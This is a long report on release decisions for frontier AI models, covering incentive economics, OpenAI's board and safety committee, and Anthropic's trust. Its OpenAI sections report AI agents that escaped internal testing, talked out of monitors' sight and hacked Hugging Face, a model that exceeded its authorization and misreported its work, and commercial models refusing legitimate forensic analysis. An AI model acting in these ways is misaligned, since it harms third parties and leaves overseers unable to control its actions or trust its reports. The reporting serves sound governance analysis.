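# Who decides whether to release a frontier AI model, and what they stand to gain or lose

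## What a release decision is and who bears its costs

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI not far behind in China. Once a company has trained one, somebody must decide who outside the company, if anyone, may use it and on what terms. By default the company decides, but its board, its founder, a regulator or a president may also take part.

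Most people affected by a release decision have no part in making it. The company keeps the revenue from the model, but if a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. If a volunteer uses it to find a flaw in widely used software, the software's users are a little safer, and the company can't charge them for that benefit. Economists call these effects external costs and external benefits because they fall on people other than the one who decides.

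### The stages of release, and which of them a company can undo

Before releasing a model, a company usually deploys it internally, where its own staff and software use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets access, and that competition may lead them to cut back outside access to keep the advantage for themselves. Outsiders see little of this internal use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies are legally required to disclose very little about it, and most of their duties begin only when they offer the system to others.

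A model can affect people outside the company that developed it even if it is never released. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its infrastructure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, summarises OpenAI's own investigation, which found that the break-in was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI had never released and was running with reduced safeguards.

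The next stage is access for vetted customers. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing used it to find and fix bugs before the public release. The stage after that is general access, where anyone who signs up can use the model through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests). The model stays on servers that the company controls. In the last stage, called open weights, the company publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone can download and run a copy.

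Companies skip stages or move through them at very different speeds. Commey compares five releases. OpenAI published the weights of the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were available as downloadable weights on the day they were announced. Moonshot began offering hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later.

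*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because that step can't be reversed. While the model runs on the company's servers, the company can monitor how people use it, slow them down, cut them off, patch the model or retire it (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). It loses all of these controls after an open-weight release. Users can retrain the model on new examples (fine-tuning), remove its safeguards and pass on the result. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Even a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes its own models' weights, so it has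 no interest in making open weights look bad.

The distinction between hosted and downloadable models is not completely sharp. A company that shuts down a hosted model ends future use of its service, but it can't undo harm already done, and someone may already have stolen the weights or trained an imitation on the model's answers. A downloadable model may also require more hardware than most people have. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3, though the smaller version of gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

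### How test results enter the decision

Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards before release. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared the twelve frameworks in existence in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (One of them, Anthropic's, has since given way to a new version.)

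The usual procedure starts with threat models, which are plausible ways a model's capabilities could lead to severe harm. The most common involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each threat model, the developer sets a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Staff then test the model, and they must try hard to bring out its full capabilities, because a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe. If the results reach the threshold, the developer must protect the weights against theft and guard against misuse. OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", which requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

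All twelve frameworks contain safeguards for deployment, but METR found conditions for halting a release in only nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Those conditions also leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which no test can determine on its own. The framework usefully makes the release question more precise, but the developer still decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and it can rewrite the framework.

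The procedure is even harder to apply to models with open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that many safety protocols assume the developer can restrict access or roll a release back. They argue that a developer who can't do either should set lower thresholds. The tests also cover only the model as the developer built it, not the modified versions that other people will make after release.

### Why the company's stakes differ from the public's

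Commey writes the objective of a private laboratory as

$$U = \pi - \chi J$$

where $\pi$ is the profit from a given release policy, $J$ is the expected harm from it (discounted over time), and $\chi$ is the share of that harm that the laboratory itself bears. A planner acting for society would count all of $J$, and would also count the benefits that never show up in $\pi$.

The share $\chi$ is small for several reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. The company has even less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

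Even if courts traced every harm and made the company pay, it could lose no more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the classic account of this limit. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either way they lose everything they have. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

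Let $x$ be a firm's spending on safety, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident, $L$ the harm and $A$ the firm's assets. The socially optimal level of spending minimises $x + p(x)L$. If $A$ is smaller than $L$, a risk-neutral firm that is liable for all the harm it causes will instead minimise $x + p(x)A$, because it can lose no more than its assets. When the harm is five times the firm's assets, the firm stops spending at the point where another dollar on safety would reduce its own expected loss by just under a dollar, even though that dollar would reduce total expected harm by almost five dollars.

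External benefits distort the decision the other way, because a company that counts only its own revenue will undervalue them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, infers the model's role from the timing, and the disclosed flaws still have to be repaired. But if even a good part of the increase is due to Mythos, users of the affected software gained a benefit that Anthropic can't charge them for. Tse and colleagues list comparable gains from open weights, such as models that small communities can adapt to their own languages.

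A developer also usually has little time to earn back what it spent on a model before a better one appears. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates from press reports that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that period and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve its users, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. The estimate is rough because it counts revenue from all of OpenAI's products; nobody outside the company has figures for a single model. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of it. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has stayed there for much more than three months. The lead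 has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

A company that holds a model back for six months may miss most of the period in which that model is most valuable. But losing the lead does not necessarily mean losing revenue. OpenAI's monthly revenue was higher at the end of 2025 than in the summer, despite competition from Gemini.

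Sevilla and colleagues add that even a model that loses money attracts customers and helps a company raise money for the next one, so a company can gain more from a release than the model earns.

A company can profit from restricting a model or from releasing it widely. Commey notes that hosted access protects subscription income and usage data, and that a company may restrict a model for those reasons even when doing so makes nobody safer. Another company may publish weights too freely because this undercuts a competitor's product while the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

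### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, in billions of dollars, and leave out rivals. A company can release a model now, delay it for six months while it improves the safeguards, or never release it. Releasing now brings a profit of 12, other public benefits of 30, and a 1% chance of harm costing 5,000. Delay cuts the profit to 3, the other benefits to 20, and the chance of harm to 0.2%. Never releasing is assumed to bring nothing, good or bad, although the Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can do harm without being released. The last four columns give the net result as each party counts it.

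| Choice | Expected harm | Society | Company that can pay at most 1,000 | Official blamed only for harm | Official facing an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | −8 | 2 | −50 | 29.5 |
| Delay six months | 10 | 13 | 1 | −10 | 20.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company releases now, even though society should delay. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 gives the company an expected loss of 10, which leaves 2 of its profit of 12. The company bears only one fifth of the full expected loss of 50, so its $\chi$ in Commey's notation is one fifth.

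Making the company pay for all the harm would lead it to shelve a model that is worth 13 to society. If the most it can pay is between 1,125 and 1,500, its best choice is to delay, which is also best for society. Above 1,500, the expected payment after a delay exceeds the profit of 3, so the company never releases the model. If it had to pay the full 5,000, it would expect to lose 38 by releasing now and 7 by delaying. With a delayed release, it would bear all of the harm but receive only 3 of the 23 in benefits.

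Giving the decision to an official doesn't solve the problem either. An official whom the public blames for harm but never thanks for benefits will refuse every release. The official in the last column counts all the benefits, including the company's profit, but only the quarter of expected harm that falls before the next election. The net value is then 12.5 for releasing now and 2.5 for delaying, so the official releases now, and favors doing so more strongly than the company does. The official would delay only if they counted at least 47.5% of the harm.

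The case for waiting depends heavily on the 1% estimate. If the true chance of harm from immediate release were 0.5%, society would net 17 by releasing now and should not wait. The break-even point is 0.58%, and no existing test can distinguish a 0.58% chance of harm from a 1% chance.

### Two ways to be wrong

A company can err by releasing a model it should have held back (wrongful release) or by holding back one it should have released (wrongful delay). In the example, releasing now leaves society 21 worse off than the six-month delay, and never releasing leaves it 13 worse off. Wrongful delay is harder to see because people who would have gained from a model seldom learn what they missed, whereas a disaster has victims and a date. This problem is well known from drug regulation.

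The response to the Hugging Face break-in is a rare case where the downside of restriction was visible. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The case involved safeguards on released models, not a decision to withhold one, and Commey warns against treating it as a controlled comparison.

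Commey's main argument is that the value of delaying a release depends on whom it delays. Well-funded attackers can steal a model, imitate it or switch to a foreign one, and small defenders mostly can't. In the paper's illustrative baseline, attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43, so restriction gives the attackers a head start. That doesn't necessarily make release the right choice, because casual criminals with no other route would gain the whole capability at once. Commey lists the real averages among the quantities that nobody has measured.

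The value of a delay depends on rivals. Commey cites July 2026 figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to these figures, the leading open-weight systems perform as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. If a rival's weights will offer the same capability by the end of a six-month delay, the delay provides time to prepare and perhaps little else, while the company still gives up its profit.

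### The right to decide and the power to decide

The person with the right to decide may not be the one who really does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the management. Each spends effort on finding out what the possible projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth $B$ to her. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, for fear of picking something worse, and gets a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$ on average. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

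$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

If, to use invented values, the board informs itself in 20% of cases and management in 90%, management's proposal prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all cases, although the board could lawfully overrule every one. Aghion and Tirole show that the agent gains more real authority when the principal has too much to oversee, when the decision is urgent, or when several superiors share the oversight. A release decision fits this description fairly well, because the company's staff run most of the tests and every week spent reading the results costs money.

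Rubber-stamping makes sense in the model because the agent's favourite project is assumed always to leave the principal at least somewhat better off. That assumption fails in the worked example, where a board or regulator that cared about society as a whole would accept a loss of 8 if it approved the company's preferred release without reading it. It would do better to refuse blindly, though it would then also lose the releases worth having.

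Real authority over a release requires information, but it also requires the power to enforce a refusal against people who want the model released. Aghion and Tirole's principal can always overrule the agent and enforce the decision. When an actual board refuses a release, staff may threaten to leave or investors may side with management. When a government refuses one, the same capability may arrive from abroad.

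That leaves five questions to ask about any arrangement, whether the decision lies with a board, a founder, a regulator or the voters:

1. Who decides, on paper and in practice?
2. What do they gain from release? It may be money, but it may also be votes or standing.
3. What do they lose if the model does harm, and is there a sum or a date beyond which they lose nothing more?
4. What do they know about the model, and from whom?
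5. Has their refusal ever held? An approval reveals little here, since a company that wanted to release a model would have done so without it.

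## OpenAI: a board that dismissed its chief executive and a committee that can halt releases

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit arm to raise money but left the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, who returned within days. The current structure, adopted in October 2025, gives a committee of the nonprofit an explicit right to halt releases.

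### The dismissal of November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. On November 17, the other four removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they had no shares that would gain value from a release or lose value from a delay.

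Much of the directors' complaint was that Altman kept them poorly informed. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told the board that a safety body OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that a director heard from an employee, rather than from Altman, that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in India before the safety body approved it.

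The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but almost no power to make the dismissal last. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, so standing by the decision risked leaving the company with almost no staff. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and the staff who wanted to follow them. Many employees had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Loyalty and the board's reluctance to explain itself also mattered.

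*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal.

Trust and safety are hard to separate here, because a board that doubts what management tells it about safety approvals can't judge a release, even one that gives it no specific cause for worry. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal can at least trust the agent's proposal to be tolerable. OpenAI's directors had lost that trust and had few other ways to check what management told them. But the board never refused to release a model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if it did. Staff who revolted over the loss of their chief executive might well have accepted a delayed product.

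### What two attorneys general secured in 2025

The nonprofit structure made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay employees in equity, as Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. OpenAI couldn't easily change that structure without the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it holds assets. Both officials police the use of charitable assets. The Delaware attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as all of humanity.

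OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After more than a year of review and negotiation, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a different one. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money against a stated public purpose and the people it affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. It also received about 26% of the equity, then worth around $130 billion. (Anthropic gives a trust the power to elect most of its board, but that trust has no such stake.)

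A memorandum of understanding between the company and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) sets out the conditions, and Delaware's are nearly the same. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", instead of balancing interests as they usually do. If the directors in the worked example followed this rule, they would use society's column instead of the company's and delay the model.

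The rule doesn't guarantee that outcome. A director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, a belief that favours release in many of the same cases as the profit motive does. The rule also applies only to questions that somebody has classed as safety or security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets those terms.

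Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

A separate contract between the foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract's terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a release has to wait for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. A busy committee would stop far more releases if it had to approve each one than if it had to object.

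Several other conditions protect the committee's position. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything it regularly receives. The foundation had one year to find at least one more director who would stay off the company's board. It must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority. The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

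These powers guard against wrongful release, but none of them can make the company release a model it wants to withhold, so they do little about wrongful delay. Directors who took "all of humanity" literally would still have to consider the people who lose out when a release is delayed.

### An advisory group, the chief executive and the committee

OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, leaves the ordinary release decision to management. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Together, the framework and the memorandum divide authority as follows.

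| Question | Who decides | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is the model, and what safeguards does it need? | Safety Advisory Group | It can only recommend |
| Are the safeguards good enough for release? | Chief executive or a delegate | The committee can demand more or halt the release |
| Should the release wait or stop? | Safety and Security Committee | It depends on others for most of its information |
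| Who sits on the company's board? | Foundation board | Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board |

In practice, the chief executive has most of the authority. He hears from the people who ran the tests, he knows what a delay will cost, and his decision to release a model stands unless the committee halts it. The committee can overrule him, but only on matters that reach it.

If the company defied the committee, the foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, who could in turn replace the chief executive. But most of the foundation's directors would then have to act against a board on which they also sit. The committee's authority therefore depends on the same power of dismissal that failed in 2023. The committee would have a better chance of imposing a three-week delay than the board had of removing the chief executive, because staff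 have little reason to resign over a delay that short.

The framework doesn't reflect the split between the foundation and the company, or the committee's power to require safeguards. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, though OpenAI promises in the framework to review it at least once a year.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, which covers internal deployment, and mostly applies to models that outsiders can use. It is also weaker. For example, the Preparedness Framework calls for work with outside evaluators, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". California can fine OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, so the company risks a legal penalty mainly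 for breaking the weaker of the two.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many others, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for an answer had delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

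This testimony, from the person best placed to know, suggests that the committee does more than sign what management sends it. Asking for data is also a sensible way for a committee that knows less than management to use its authority, since it can slow a release without first concluding that the model is dangerous.

But OpenAI was defending itself against the claim that its nonprofit had lost control, so it had an interest in showing an active committee. The public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long they were delayed, or what changed in the meantime. A two-day delay for a missing test and a two-month delay for better safeguards would both fit his description. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse.

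### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested the committee's oversight of OpenAI's unreleased models. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand why it mattered. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

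The agents then found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. The company did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Employees had several chances to stop this, each with hours or days to decide. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, so it included the decision to resume the evaluations. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the message board or the server crash. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is a reasonable task but comes after the harm.

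The committee's power to halt a release did not help because no release was pending. To stop the July evaluations, its members would have needed to hear about the warning signs within days, either from their own staff or through a rule requiring the company to report incidents to them. Such a rule may exist. If it does, either it did not work in July or the committee received the reports and let the evaluations continue.

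### Clearing Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused some of the work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18 it announced that a significant number of training and evaluation workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

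OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the designation. OpenAI now believed that Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company began releasing it that week, less than a month after its first warning.

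The Preparedness Framework had not specified what a Critical model would need. OpenAI had committed to updating it before any model reached that level, but as Not For Private Gain points out, Astra was designated Critical before the update. The company instead announced measures for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. These may have been good measures, but OpenAI set the standard when it already had a finished product that would have to meet it, which is when a company is least likely to set a demanding one.

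That should have made the committee's review especially important. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If so, the release shows that the committee consented or at least raised no lasting objection. It doesn't show how thorough the review was, or whether the members obtained any of the safeguards. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

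### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and pausing training

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the model had also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

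CBS News and ITPro attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming a person or committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated would normally make it. The committee may have asked for it, or management may have acted before the committee had to.

Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned release at a time when a new model may have only a few months to earn back its cost. That counts against the view that a company will release anything it can sell. But the decision was probably easier than most. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, on which GPT-6.1 had improved. That trade-off concerns the quality of the product as much as its safety,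 and here OpenAI's commercial interest and the public interest both favored withholding the model. The two would diverge over a model that served its users perfectly but made it easier for some of them to attack other people.

OpenAI may have continued to use GPT-6.1 internally. ITPro notes that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model, and the Hugging Face agents had escaped during internal testing.

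OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In an essay of November 30, the company said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It has published no figure for the size of that disadvantage. In the same essay, OpenAI said it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it called for shared safeguards at successive capability thresholds. Calling for shared safeguards makes sense even for a purely self-interested firm, because a firm that pauses loses much less ground if all its rivals pause too.

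Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The same people could have decided the other way, and outsiders would have had little means of knowing that the tests had gone badly. (The US government had already taken a hand in an earlier OpenAI release, when it limited GPT-5.6 in June.)

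### Independence, time and staff

Critics worried about the committee's independence from the start. Bartlett told CalMatters in October 2025 that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the agreement, but that everything would depend on who its members were and how they were related to OpenAI. Altman had served on an earlier version of the committee with Kolter, whose appointment OpenAI announced in 2024.

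By early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee's members come from the foundation's board, so all of them but Kolter were company directors too. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo, who remained on the board after 2023, runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, appointed in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers.

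Altman invests in several of OpenAI's suppliers and partners. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the restructuring, puts his stakes at more than $2 billion across about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

These ties don't all favour release. A bank may want the newest model early, but it would also be an obvious target for anyone using that model to break into computer systems. The foundation itself has the most direct financial interest. Not For Private Gain estimates that the foundation's stake was worth between $190 billion and $221.5 billion after OpenAI's funding round in March 2026. A delay that took 1% off the company's value would cost the foundation about $2 billion on paper, roughly twice the minimum it planned to spend in the following year. Under the mission-only rule, directors must ignore such a loss. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker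 interviewed, doubts that they can: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The outside directors of 2023 had few ties to large companies or to OpenAI's investors, and their decision to dismiss the chief executive was reversed within a week. Directors who run large companies and know the investors might find it easier to uphold a decision to block a release, but they may also be less inclined to make one.

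The committee's other weakness is that its members are part-time directors with limited time for the work, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff to help them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He had been asked about staff for safety research, so his answer may not reflect how the foundation handles oversight, but it leaves out the committee's main job of overseeing the company.

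The memorandum gives the foundation a way to fix this. The company must supply whatever staff, models and research access the foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and the foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree. If the committee has no staff, the board could obtain some. Staff on loan would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would do better to hire at least a few people of its own.

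OpenAI's most substantial response came on September 9, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also did foundational work on training language models with human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on model evaluation for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he also counts as the required second director who serves only the foundation. He still advises the government, but in that role he recuses himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

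Christiano is not an obvious choice for a company that wants a compliant overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He also said that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside.

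*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is fair as a description of the board, but the appointment changes the committee more. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a member who can read a technical evaluation and see what is missing makes the principal more likely to be informed. OpenAI would also have reason to avoid losing Christiano, because his public resignation would draw attention that a quiet disagreement inside the committee would not. But he can't vote on the company's board, and he is one part-time director.

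Outside testers may also give the committee information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin examining the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They would help the committee most if they could report to it directly.

### What outsiders can check and enforce

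The company's annual mission report could settle several of these questions. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to disclose when the committee had delayed models, what staff the committee had, and what it had heard before the Hugging Face attack. It also asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a planned stock-market listing. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September 2026. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October, and there is still no sign of a report.

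California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more access to OpenAI than the public does. Under the memorandum, senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one foundation committee must be available twice a year. He can take disputes about the agreement to court in San Francisco. When he accepted the restructuring, he said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

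On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If that is true, regular meetings have not given the attorney general the information he needs.

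OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It said it has investigated the incident openly and will keep working with Bonta's office. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* includes both the company's statement and Bonta's claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges. An order to surrender profits would reduce the financial incentive, which the mission-only rule only requires directors to disregard. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would also have a judge enforce safeguards that the committee can already require.

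## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. A trust elects most of its directors instead, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept a majority of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters.

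### The design of 2023

In 2023 Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. A director who gave up profit to protect the public would still answer to stockholders who wanted that profit. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder with no financial stake in the profits.

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. One of them, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. Anthropic has since announced the appointment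 of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and its website also lists the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

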